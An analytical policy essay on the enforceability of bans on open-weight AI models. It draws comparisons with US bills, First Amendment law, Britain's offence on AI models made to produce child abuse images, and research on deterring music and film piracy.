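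The administration then shifted its complaint from open weights to distillation, the training of a model on another model's outputs. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying American models on a large scale but defended open development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. The same week, British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly less capable of cyberattacks than other leading models, which weakened the case for an emergency ban.

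In August the White House settled on a scheme that lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the scheme's unpublished document explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. The document left policy on Chinese models unresolved.

Uren had thought that some Chinese technology companies would almost certainly go on the Entity List. But Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that in June the US government had held off listing DeepSeek to avoid friction with Beijing, even though an official panel had approved the listing. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had still not listed any Chinese developer of open-weight models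 over distillation. Zhou found narrower restrictions instead, such as bans on government purchases.

In November the Commerce Department tightened its controls on American AI chips in overseas data centres, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The controls could slow development of the next Chinese model, but they don't affect copies of Kimi K3 that people already have.

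### Whether platforms and cloud companies make a ban enforceable

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks a narrower ban could work. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he calls banning all open models "a terrible idea" but wants the government to test the most capable ones and outlaw those that fail. He argues that the tests would have no force without such a ban.

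MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng for the opposing view that published weights "are shared globally in minutes", so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that gun-control opponents make the same argument, yet governments still ban guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images. He also argues that people would have to get a banned model from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on a cloud company's servers, and US law can reach both. The model would survive underground, but ordinary users would find it about as unattractive as other goods on the dark web.

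Peng is right about small models. The 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B downloads in about two minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A model the size of Kimi K3 would take about three hours at 4 bits, which is still far too little time for a court to intervene. MacCarthy's claim about platforms and clouds is too strong for small models, which people can share and run without either. It holds up better for the largest models, at least until smaller ones are as capable.

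The comparison with guns is also weaker than it looks, because somebody has to manufacture and transport each gun, and a buyer can't copy it. Laws against copyright infringement and child abuse images are closer parallels because they cover files, but the existence of those laws doesn't show how many people obey them.

MacCarthy and Peng both expect legitimate American companies to obey a ban. Peng considers this the ban's drawback, while MacCarthy considers it part of the benefit, because fewer people would come across a dangerous model. They disagree about how many would-be attackers would give up if the model were harder to find. A determined foreign intelligence service certainly wouldn't, but a teenager curious about hacking might.

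The US government could test an American developer's model before publication and block its release, which would keep copies from spreading. It has no such power over Moonshot, which gave eleven days' notice of its plan to publish Kimi K3. MacCarthy admits that suppliers outside US jurisdiction are the real enforcement problem, and proposes cooperating with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons. He would also make passing the tests a condition of access to the American market. That might persuade a Chinese company that sells services in the United States to comply, but not someone who uploads the files anonymously.

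### Strict rules for companies, lighter ones for individuals

A different proposal would bar companies from using unapproved models and punish individuals only for using a model with intent to harm. Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, has endorsed part of it. The stricter rule would apply to companies, whose violations are more likely to be detected because they have auditors, IT departments, and employees who may report them. A company also usually has more to lose from an investigation than it saves by running a cheaper model.

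Under the rule for individuals, keeping or running an unapproved model for harmless purposes would not be an offence. The rule would add little to existing law. It would mainly help prosecutors who could prove a harmful purpose but couldn't fit the conduct into an existing offence.

Without an exception for defensive work, the company rule could have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM 5.2 to investigate the break-in. In a commentary for the Atlantic Council, the lawyer JP Schnapper-Casteras asked supporters of a ban on Chinese models what happens when an American startup improves a Chinese model, or a company in Europe hosts the altered version. The company rule would need an answer to the same question. If approval covers only the original files, every altered copy needs a new approval, but if it covers all versions derived from them, a company could remove the safeguards and still be using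 an approved model.

### Bills pending in late 2026

Most of the main bills before Congress regulate developers. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting one that would require AI companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that the bill would apply to the most advanced models and that the senators had not published its text. Hawley had also moved towards regulating developers, with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Their AI Risk Evaluation Act, reproduced by Congress.wiki, would require developers of advanced systems to join a government testing programme and hand over their weights on request.

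A House bill described by Rep. Ted Lieu's office would require companies to be able to shut down their models, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order. No developer could shut down downloaded copies.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September, comes closest to reaching individuals. According to the sponsors' summary, it would forbid any person or entity to develop or deploy superintelligent AI, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals. Its definition includes systems that people can "easily" modify to match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. If an open-weight model met that definition, running it at home might count as deploying it, although the summary doesn't mention possession or private use.

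Unlike Hawley's import bill, this one would also raise the chance of detection, at least for companies. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that AI laboratories would have to give a new federal department complete access to their computers and buildings. That would help inspectors find a secret training run in a data centre, but not a model copied onto someone's home computer.

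None of these bills makes it a crime simply to have a model. The table shows how the main proposals treat the six acts that a law could prohibit.

| Proposal | Acts it targets | Who would face penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley's import ban | Downloading from abroad, probably; hosting, if the platform brings in the files | Anyone |
| Host-liability order considered in 2025 | Hosting; offering as a service | American companies |
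| MacCarthy's ban on models that fail tests | Publishing; hosting; offering as a service | Mainly developers, platforms and cloud companies |
| Proposal that Mollick endorsed in part | Running without approval, for companies; running with intent to harm, for individuals | Companies and harmful users |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Publishing, if the government blocks release | Developers |
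| Sanders and Casar's bill | Publishing and offering as a service, if these count as deploying; possibly running | Anyone |

### Free-speech limits on controlling weights

Lawyers disagree about whether publishing weights is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In the 1990s the government stopped a doctoral student, Daniel Bernstein, from publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled for him on the ground that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the opinion, but other courts adopted its reasoning. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla cited these cases when they warned the government that controls on publishing weights could violate the First Amendment and hinder scientific discussion.

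Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, disagrees, arguing that programmers can read source code, but even experts can't read billions of weights and understand what they mean. Weights are mainly used to make a computer do something. Rozenshtein allows that a ban might still violate the rights of people who want to use a model, much as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even though nobody reads the game's machine code. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, puts more emphasis on users' rights, arguing that Americans have a right to receive what AI systems produce. This objection would apply more strongly to a ban on running models than to a rule against distributing weights.

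Even if weights are speech, the government might be able to restrict them because of what they do. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program that broke DVD copy protection was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, largely because of the data the app collected on Americans. That reasoning fits open weights poorly, because a model running on a user's own computer need not send data to China.

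Licensing raises a further problem because it stops publication before any court has found it unlawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. Such a system could probably survive a court challenge if it were narrow, fast and based on evidence of danger, although Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, believes that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate. A possession offence would face another obstacle, because the Supreme Court has protected people's right to keep at home some material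 that the government may ban from sale, though that right does not cover child abuse images.

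## Bans on possessing child abuse images and the AI models made to produce them

Britain and the United States both imprison people for possessing images of child sexual abuse, even if they neither made nor shared them. Police enforce this ban more heavily than any other ban on possessing files, large technology companies help them, and hardly anyone defends the people they arrest. A ban on open-weight models would probably get much less help, so the record of enforcing the ban on these images is close to the best a government could hope for. In April 2026 Britain's Parliament also passed a ban on possessing AI models made to produce such images, which is the closest thing so far to a ban on possessing model weights.

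### How police find people who have the images

Many investigations start with a report from an online service. American law requires services that discover abuse images to report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house that passes the reports to police in the United States and abroad. The law doesn't require services to search for the images, but most big services scan what their users upload. NCMEC received 20.5 million reports in 2024. Britain now imposes a similar duty. Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety* describes regulations that require certain services to register with the National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads British work against serious crime, and to report the abuse material they detect.

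Scanning software mainly compares each picture's digital fingerprint with a database of fingerprints from images that police or charities have already identified. Microsoft designed its widely used version, PhotoDNA, so that resizing or lightly editing a picture barely changes the fingerprint. The British police database holds millions of files from past investigations, according to a government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Collectors trade the same pictures for years, so one recorded picture can lead police to many people.

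Police also find suspects by joining forums under false identities, recording the internet addresses of people who offer known files on file-sharing networks, and sometimes taking over whole sites. In 2025 Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced the closure of Kidflix, a video site with 1.8 million registered users over three years. Investigators had identified 1,393 suspects and arrested 79 of them. That is about one identified suspect for every 1,300 registered users, though some people probably had several accounts and more arrests may have followed.

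Police usually search a suspect's devices late in an investigation, when they already have a reason to suspect that person. Someone who generates images with AI at home and keeps them there gives police no such reason. Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, allegedly made hundreds of abuse images on a personal laptop with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. According to the appeal judgment in his case, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026), Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent such images to a minor and explained how to make them. Police linked the account to Anderegg and searched his home. There is no sign that anyone had noticed the model or the images while they stayed on the laptop.

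### A rough chance of arrest

The NCA reports that British police arrest about 1,000 people a month for online child sexual abuse offences, or 12,000 a year. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet puts the number of people in the UK with a sexual interest in children at up to 840,000. Dividing the yearly arrests by that number gives an annual chance of arrest of about 1.4%.

Both numbers fit the question badly. The arrests include people who groomed children online, as well as those who looked at images. The 840,000 is the top of an estimate of how many people have a sexual interest in children. Many of them never look for images, and some people who do look have no lasting sexual interest in children. In a survey of 8,718 German men by Beate Dombert and colleagues, 2.4% said they had viewed abuse images. The same share of British men would be about 650,000, but that includes anyone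 who looked once, many years ago. The table shows how much the answer depends on the number of people who look for images in a given year.

| Assumed number of offenders | Chance of arrest in a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 6% | 46% |
| 840,000 | 1.4% | 13% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.6% | 6% |

The figure for the United States is probably lower. Its specialist police units, the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, made about 12,600 arrests in fiscal year 2024. If 2.4% of American men have viewed the images, that is about three million men, with an annual chance of arrest of 0.4%, although some federal arrests are missing from the count. The risk also varies widely between people. Someone who sends known images through Instagram will probably be caught fairly soon, while someone who uses only encrypted services and dark-web sites may never be caught.

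The law allows heavy penalties. In England and Wales the maximum is five years in prison for possessing an image and ten for making one, which the courts take to include downloading. Courts there convict several thousand people a year of image offences, but many first offenders stay out of prison. The former BBC newsreader Huw Edwards received a six-month suspended sentence in 2024. American federal courts sentence about 1,400 people a year for these crimes and must impose at least five years on anyone convicted of receiving the images. In both places, people who are arrested can lose their careers, their marriages and contact with their children long before any trial.

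Nobody has measured how many more people would look at child abuse images if possession were legal. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds these images online and gets them removed, found more AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey 2026) gives the totals as 6,310 for the half-year and 4,512 for 2025. The charity's factsheet also reports that AI-generated videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Britain banned possession of such material long before these models existed, so the ban didn't prevent the growth, though there might have been more without it.

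These counts also depend on how hard people look. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) covers a study by the research institute Childlight, which warned that limited data obscure the scale of the problem. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that most of the AI-related reports NCMEC received in 2025 came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data it collected to train models. A company that checks its own training data can greatly increase the number of reports even if offenders' behavior doesn't change.

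Someone who looks for child abuse images in Britain probably has around a 1% chance of being arrested each year, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower. Most adults would never look even if there were no risk, because the images revolt them, so widespread compliance with this law is poor evidence that deterrence works. People would feel no such revulsion at keeping a copy of a general-purpose model such as Kimi K3. To get the same compliance with a ban on these models, a government would have to rely much more on fear of arrest, and it would start with less help from the companies that see people's files.

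### Warnings to people looking for illegal material

An on-screen warning costs far less than an arrest, and experimental evidence suggests that it turns some people back. Jeremy Prichard, a criminologist at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues built a fitness website aimed at young men. They placed advertisements on it for "barely legal" pornography, a lawful genre with adults who look very young, because they could not ethically offer anything closer to abuse images. Men who clicked either went straight to the supposed pornography site or first saw one of four randomly assigned warnings. The warnings were about harm to the viewer, harm to the people pictured, police's ability to trace users, and the possibility that the material was illegal.

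The 419 men did not know they were in an experiment. About 73% of those who saw no warning tried to enter the site, compared with about half of those who saw a warning about the police or the law. Warnings about harm had a less clear effect. In a second experiment, the team advertised free pornography to men who would upload sexual images of women. About 60% of those who saw no warning went ahead, compared with roughly 40% of those who saw one.

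These effects are large for short on-screen messages, but the researchers measured only a single click and couldn't see whether the men who turned back looked elsewhere. Men who respond to an advertisement for a lawful genre probably have weaker motives than people who collect abuse images, yet about half of those who saw a legal warning still carried on.

A test on Pornhub was much larger but had a weaker design. In March 2022, the site's owner worked with the IWF and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child abuse prevention charity, to add a chatbot to the British version of the site. Anyone who searched with words linked to child abuse saw a warning instead of results, and often a chatbot that offered confidential help. A University of Tasmania team that included Prichard evaluated about 18 months of data, in which users triggered 4.4 million warnings. Such searches became less common over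 the period, and in 82% of the sessions with a warning, the user did not appear to search for abuse material again.

The evaluation had no control group, so other changes could have caused some of the decline. A user could also return in a new session or try another site. Very few people took up the offer of help. The chatbot led to 1,656 requests for more information, 490 visits to the charity's website and about 68 calls or online chats.

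The evidence from search engines includes a comparison group, which the Pornhub evidence lacks. In 2013 Google and Microsoft's Bing began blocking results for abuse-related searches and showing warnings. The researcher Chad Steel found that such searches fell by about 67% within a year, while the Russian search engine Yandex, which had made no such changes, saw no similar fall. Because Google and Bing also blocked results, it's unclear from Steel's figures how much of the fall the warnings caused. Some users probably switched to new code words or to the dark web.

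A hosting platform could show the same kind of warning to anyone about to download a restricted model. The warning would arrive before the offence, unlike the notices that copyright holders send to people who have already shared a film. It would probably put off some curious people, and a possession offence would let the platform truthfully warn them that having the model is illegal. But people who read that police can trace them while they look for abuse images have good reason to believe it, because they have seen such arrests in the news for years. They would have less reason to believe a warning about a new law on model files, because they would not yet have seen arrests under it.

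### What section 72 prohibits

Making or possessing AI-generated abuse images was already illegal in Britain, but possessing a model trained to produce them was legal. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) closes this gap in England and Wales by making it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" that is "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images. Parallel sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland.

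The word "thing" includes programs, electronic information and services, so it covers a complete set of weights, a small add-on file that changes the images a model produces, and a website that generates images on request. In England and Wales the images include photographs, realistic fakes and certain drawings, but the Scottish version leaves out the drawings. The maximum sentence is five years, and an offender sentenced to 12 months or more in prison also goes on the sex offenders' register.

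Unlike Hawley's proposed ban on importing Chinese AI, section 72 applies to copies that people already have when the law takes effect, so anyone who has one will have to delete it.

The prosecution must prove that the defendant possessed the file, and that someone had made or adapted it for producing abuse images. The defendant must prove any defence. One defence covers people who received the model without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Another covers people who did not know what the model was and had no cause to suspect it. In English law a defendant generally has to show only that a defence is more likely true than not, but this is still a burden for someone with thousands of model files on a disk. A hobbyist who had downloaded a vaguely described model for adult images, for example, would have to persuade a jury that nothing about it was suspicious.

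Police, intelligence agencies and the communications regulator, Ofcom, have defences for their own work. Researchers have no general "legitimate reason" defence, although British law provides one for possessing the images themselves. The factsheet instead cites a separate power that lets ministers authorise organisations to hold these models for testing. Without that authorisation, safety researchers who find such a model while studying a hosting platform would have to be careful about saving a copy.

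Internet providers get more protection. A company commits no offence by merely carrying data, or by storing temporary copies to speed up transmission if it meets certain conditions. A company that hosts files for its users is also protected if it did not know that a file was an illegal model and removes it promptly after finding out. This gives a platform such as Hugging Face a strong reason to act on complaints but little reason to search its millions of models. Directors and managers can also be guilty if their company commits the offence with their consent or connivance.

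Under the Act, running or moderating an online service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse carries up to ten years in prison, twice the maximum for possessing an AI model made to produce abuse images. The Act also extends an existing ban on possessing "paedophile manuals" to cover guides on making AI abuse images. The IWF found one such guide, for a mainstream image model, circulating on dark-web forums in March 2023.

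None of this yet shows how section 72 works in practice. Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers decide when most of the Act's provisions start. A first batch took effect on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). As of 25 August, the Act's official text still marked section 72 as "prospective", meaning that it had no start date. In November the Ministry of Justice announced that four other sections were in force, according to Powell's *MOJ circular*. There is no public sign that ministers have brought the offence into force since then or that prosecutors have charged anyone with it. Pandey and others describe these models as already illegal, apparently because Parliament has passed the law.

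### The models it leaves alone

Offenders usually start with an ordinary image model. The factsheet describes people fine-tuning one on large collections of abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and then selling the resulting model. The IWF found an anonymous web page that linked to models reproducing the likenesses of 128 named victims. Such a model has no innocent use, so almost nobody who possesses one can claim to be a harmless hobbyist.

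Section 72 does not cover Stable Diffusion itself. The offence applies only to models that someone made or adapted to produce abuse images. Stable Diffusion can produce them, as the Anderegg case suggests, but its developers made it to produce pictures in general. The government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The offence also will not affect the millions of people who have a general-purpose image model for ordinary reasons.

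Some cases will be harder to classify. Anderegg allegedly added software components that let Stable Diffusion draw human genitalia. If other people had made those components for adult pornography, each part might have been lawful on its own in Britain. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who combines the parts to make abuse images has adapted the model for that use. The defence could answer that the model was still general-purpose and that only the written prompts made it depict children. In most such cases police would also find abuse images, which are easier to prosecute.

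This test would be of little use against the models that worry national security officials. Strong general models can find and exploit software flaws without being built for it, and defenders need that ability too. A law modelled on section 72 could ban a version of Qwen that someone had fine-tuned to write ransomware, but not Qwen itself. To ban Qwen, the government would have to prohibit models by name or by their scores on a test of dangerous abilities.

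Parliament took a different approach to "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. A government summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists offences of making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply them, but not possessing them. The police guidance in the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, also focuses on making and supplying the tools. According to DWF, some of the rules on these tools were already in force in July.

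| | Child abuse images | Models made to produce them | Nudification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making | Crime | Crime under section 72 | Crime |
| Supplying | Crime | Crime under section 72 | Crime |
| Possessing | Crime | Crime under section 72 | No offence |
| Longest sentence for possession | 5 years | 5 years | None |

People who use a nudification tool can still commit a crime, because other British laws ban creating or sharing fake intimate images of adults without their consent. Punishing suppliers makes sense when most users rely on a few apps and websites, which police and regulators can find by searching as a customer would. It does less to stop people who run an image model on their own computers. Possessing a tool made to undress pictures of children would be a crime under section 72.

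### Fifteen seconds at the border

The Act also lets border officers search devices without a long forensic examination. An officer who reasonably suspects that a traveller's phone or laptop contains child abuse images can require the traveller to unlock it. A traveller who refuses without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, and the officer can arrest them and seize the device. Software then checks the device against the police database in about 15 seconds, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, and alerts the officer to any match without displaying the image.

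In trials, officers asked travellers for permission to search their devices, and more than 80% agreed. Of the 44 devices that officers examined, 70% (about 31) produced useful intelligence, and a third of those cases (about ten) concerned the protection of children. Officers presumably had reasons for choosing these travellers, so the rate among all travellers would be far lower. Surprisingly many people with something to hide agreed to a search, perhaps because they thought a refusal would look worse or didn't expect so quick a scan to find anything.

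The scan finds only files already in the database, and the government acknowledges that it will miss new images. AI makes this weakness worse because a model can produce thousands of new images. That strengthens the case for targeting the models, which offenders share and which are fewer than the images they produce.

But a list of known files suits models poorly, because any alteration to a file changes its ordinary fingerprint. Fine-tuning usually changes most weights only a little, so investigators could devise a fingerprint that tolerates small changes, as PhotoDNA does for images. It might show that a file descends from Stable Diffusion, but not whether someone had trained it on abuse images or on landscape paintings. To find that out, investigators would need the training pictures, the seller's description or a test of the model, and a test could create new illegal images. The Act protects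 police who run such tests as part of an investigation.

Models also go out of date. A collector may keep the same picture for 20 years, but people replace a model when a better one appears, and others then modify the new one. The list would need constant additions to keep up with the versions in use.

A ban on named general-purpose models would be easier to enforce with a scan, because officers might only have to prove that a file descended from a banned model. The scan could check for a fairly short list of files, made up of the official releases and the most popular altered versions, and would catch people who took no precautions. Others could encrypt the file, or delete it before travelling and download it again afterwards. Officers would also need grounds for suspicion, which in child abuse image cases often come from a platform's report or a previous conviction. Private use of a model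 would rarely provide any.

### Private possession under the US Constitution

American courts give people more protection for what they keep at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police searching a man's house for evidence of illegal betting found obscene films instead. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for possessing them. It held that the government may ban the sale of obscene material but may not punish someone merely for having it at home.

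The Court made an exception for child abuse images in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990). It reasoned that the images continue to harm the children in them, that a possession offence encourages people to destroy the images, and that reducing demand would reduce abuse. It also observed that producers and distributors had gone underground, which made it difficult or impossible to solve the problem by targeting supply alone. Supporters of a possession offence for open weights could make the same argument about models that circulate outside the big platforms.

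That exception covers only images involving real children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a ban on realistic images made without real children, and rejected the argument that such images might encourage abuse or make it harder to prosecute people for real ones. Congress responded with a narrower law against obscene images of children, including wholly artificial ones. Prosecutors used it to charge Anderegg with possession, among other offences.

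On 25 August 2026 the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. The government had conceded that the images did not depict any actual child. Judge Lee, writing for the court, expressed concern about applying the old precedents when AI images are "virtually indistinguishable" from real ones, but concluded that only the Supreme Court could change those precedents. The ruling covers only the possession charge, and Anderegg still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor, so the right to keep such images may not help someone who also makes them.

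Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, notes that Britain has no real counterpart to these constitutional limits. British law treats a realistic fake much like a photograph, whether or not it shows a real child, and Parliament could extend the ban to models without working around a case like *Stanley*.

It is unclear how the American precedents apply to model weights. A model fine-tuned on pictures of real abuse would fit the reasoning in *Osborne* fairly well, because making it exploited those children again. It would be harder to ban people from keeping at home a model that produces artificial images and was not trained on any such pictures. Models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons raise a different question, because the danger is in what people can do with them, not in the ideas they express. In a footnote to *Stanley*, the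 Court said that its decision did not stop governments from banning possession of narcotics, firearms or stolen goods. Prosecutors would argue that a dangerous model is more like a firearm than like the films in *Stanley*, and defendants would argue the opposite.

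## Lawsuits, warnings and site blocking against music and film piracy

Music and film piracy is a closer parallel to running a banned AI model than child abuse images are, because tens of millions of ordinary people took part and felt no revulsion that would have stopped them. Since 2003, copyright owners and governments have sued these people, sent them warnings, closed the websites they used and blocked others. Economists have measured the results unusually well because they can track sales and web traffic from week to week. Fear of getting caught reduced piracy, but in the clearest case the effect lasted about six months.

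### Suing people who shared songs

In June 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade body of the big American record companies, announced that it would sue individuals for sharing music. Its investigators could find them easily because networks such as Kazaa made anyone who offered songs visible to all other users. An investigator searched for a song, noted the internet addresses of the computers offering it, and used a legal order to get the customers' names from their internet providers. As Bachmann (2007) points out in *Lesson Spurned?*, the industry mainly wanted to frighten everyone else, rather than reform the people it sued.

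The announcement alone reduced file-sharing. Internet News' *File-Sharing Dips After RIAA Threat* reported that the file-sharing program Morpheus had 15% fewer users in the week ending 6 July than in the week before, and iMesh had 16% fewer. The first lawsuits followed in September. In surveys by the Pew Internet Project, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% that spring to 14% at the end of the year, though some people had probably kept downloading and just stopped admitting it. By early 2005 the share had risen to about 22%, although some of those people were buying songs from legal stores.

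Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity*, tracked what more than 2,000 file sharers offered on the network, so their results didn't depend on honest answers. The file sharers shared less after the legal threats. Those who had offered the most files cut back much more than the rest, which fits the RIAA's statement that it would go after heavy sharers first. But most of the music remained available. One person who keeps sharing can supply thousands of downloaders, so even a large fall in the number of sharers may not make songs much harder to find.

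The RIAA sued about 35,000 people, roughly 6,700 a year, before it stopped bringing new cases at the end of 2008. If 25 million Americans were sharing music in a typical year, a plausible figure given surveys of the time, the annual chance of being sued was about one in 3,750. Most defendants settled for about $3,000 to $5,000, so the average sharer's expected cost was about a dollar a year.

The few who fought in court risked far more. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman, went through three trials over 24 songs, and juries awarded the record companies $222,000, $1.92 million and $1.5 million. In 2012 an appeals court set the damages at the lowest of the three amounts. Joel Tenenbaum, a student in Boston, was ordered to pay $675,000 over 30 songs. If every defendant had owed as much as Tenenbaum, the expected cost of sharing would have been about $180 a year, more than a music subscription,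 but few defendants could have paid that much.

These awards also came too late to explain much of the fall in downloading. According to Pew's figures, downloading had fallen furthest in 2003, four years before a jury awarded anything. People seem to have reacted to the news that the industry was suing users, and then to have noticed that they hadn't been sued themselves. This fits the general finding that the perceived risk of a penalty matters more than its size.

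The RIAA never had to search its targets' computers, because they were advertising their files. The same method would catch some people who share banned models. Someone who downloads a model through BitTorrent usually uploads pieces of it to others at the same time, and an investigator who joins the exchange can record their IP address. A download from an ordinary website is visible only to the website and perhaps the internet provider. Once someone has the model, nobody else can see them running it at home.

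### Sweden's six months of caution

From 1 April 2009, a Swedish law known as IPRED, after the European directive it implemented, let copyright holders ask a court for the name behind an internet address. Piracy was already illegal, so the law mainly raised the chance that a file sharer would face a claim.

*Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which made no such change at the time. Over the next six months, Swedish internet traffic was 16% lower and music sales were 36% higher than the comparison implied they would otherwise have been. Traffic is a crude measure of piracy, but file sharing accounted for much of it. If file sharing made up half of all Swedish traffic, a 16% fall would mean that about a third of it had disappeared.

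The law's effect almost vanished after six months. Hardly anyone had enforced it. Audiobook publishers brought the best-known early case against an internet provider, and it spent years in appeals and reached the European Union's highest court. Some providers stopped keeping the records that would have identified their customers. Swedes who had expected a wave of lawsuits saw that it was not coming, much as British drivers had learned after 1967 that police would rarely test their breath.

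The benefit may have been limited to music, because an earlier version of the research, *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010), found no effect on cinema or DVD sales. Legal streaming was also spreading at the time, and *Swedish music sales rise post-piracy* (Beard, 2009) reported that the law was only one of two likely reasons for that year's 18% rise in sales. The comparison with Norway and Finland removes the influence of streaming only if streaming grew at a similar pace in all three countries. But the gain in music sales disappeared after six months while streaming continued, which suggests that the law caused a good part of it.

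A ban on possessing models could likewise produce a sharp fall in downloads in its first weeks, which officials might mistake for lasting success.

### Two studies of France's warnings

France tried a gentler approach with a 2009 law that set up an agency called HADOPI. The agency received reports of internet addresses used to share films and music illegally. It emailed the account holder a warning, sent a registered letter after a second violation, and could refer a third to the courts. Judges could originally suspend an internet connection for up to a month, but the government abolished that penalty in 2013.

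Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, found that France's anti-piracy law raised sales on Apple's iTunes store by 22–25%. They used weekly figures from the four biggest record companies to compare French sales with those in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium. French sales closely followed sales in the other five countries until March 2009, then pulled ahead. The rise was 30% for rap and hip-hop, which French listeners pirated most, 17% for rock and pop, and 7% for less pirated genres such as classical and jazz. These differences are consistent with pirates having started to buy music, but they are too uncertain to prove it.

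Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* that France's graduated response law had no substantial deterrent effect. They used a May 2012 survey of 2,000 French internet users, 22% of whom shared files illegally on the networks that HADOPI monitored. On average, respondents put the chance of detection at 36%. If the law deterred people, those who thought detection likely should have shared less.

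People who put their risk of being caught ten percentage points higher were about one percentage point less likely to share files. Even that small difference could be misleading, because people who have shared files for years without trouble will naturally think the risk is low. To correct for this, the researchers used the fact that some respondents wrongly believed HADOPI could detect people who swapped files on memory sticks and hard drives. These respondents gave higher estimates of the risk, but the researchers argued that they had no other reason to share more or less online. When the researchers used only the differences in perceived risk that came from this mistake, the effect on file sharing was no longer statistically significant.

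Arnold and colleagues also explain why warnings might not deter anyone from starting to share files. Someone who has never received a warning can share files until one arrives and then stop without being penalized. In their model, a higher chance of detection should only persuade people to share less before the first warning, and the survey showed no clear sign of that either.

The two findings are compatible. The sales study compares France before and after people heard about the law, while the survey compares French people with each other three years later, so the survey would miss any effect that the law had on everybody. The rise in sales was also small in absolute terms, at about 90,000 songs a week, or roughly one extra song a year for every eleven internet users in France. A few per cent of pirates could have bought all the extra songs while the rest kept pirating.

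Arnold and colleagues think that publicity about legal services, rather than fear, explains the extra sales. The timing doesn't fit this well, because sales had already risen in the spring of 2009, when parliament was still debating the bill. HADOPI didn't begin its promotional work until mid-2010, and it sent its first warnings that autumn. News coverage of the 2009 debate may have both frightened people and helped them learn where to buy music legally.

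The sales study has the stronger design because it uses real purchases, a comparison group and a clear date, while the survey relies on people's own accounts of breaking the law and on an imprecise statistical correction. But only one country passed the law, so anything else that happened in France that spring could have affected the sales result. Four-fifths of French music sales were still physical and don't appear in the data. The record industry supplied the figures and paid Danaher to present the findings to it. Danaher, Smith and Telang later complained that people were interpreting their results in ways they had not intended. Because the rise came before any warnings, the study is evidence about the effect of announcing a law rather than enforcing it.

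HADOPI monitored only file-sharing networks, where it could see users' addresses, and 30% of respondents pirated through other channels, such as direct-download websites. Arnold and colleagues found signs that people with many pirates in their social circle moved from the monitored networks to the unmonitored channels, which may be the survey's most useful finding. Someone looking for a banned model would benefit at least as much from friends who know which channels are safe.

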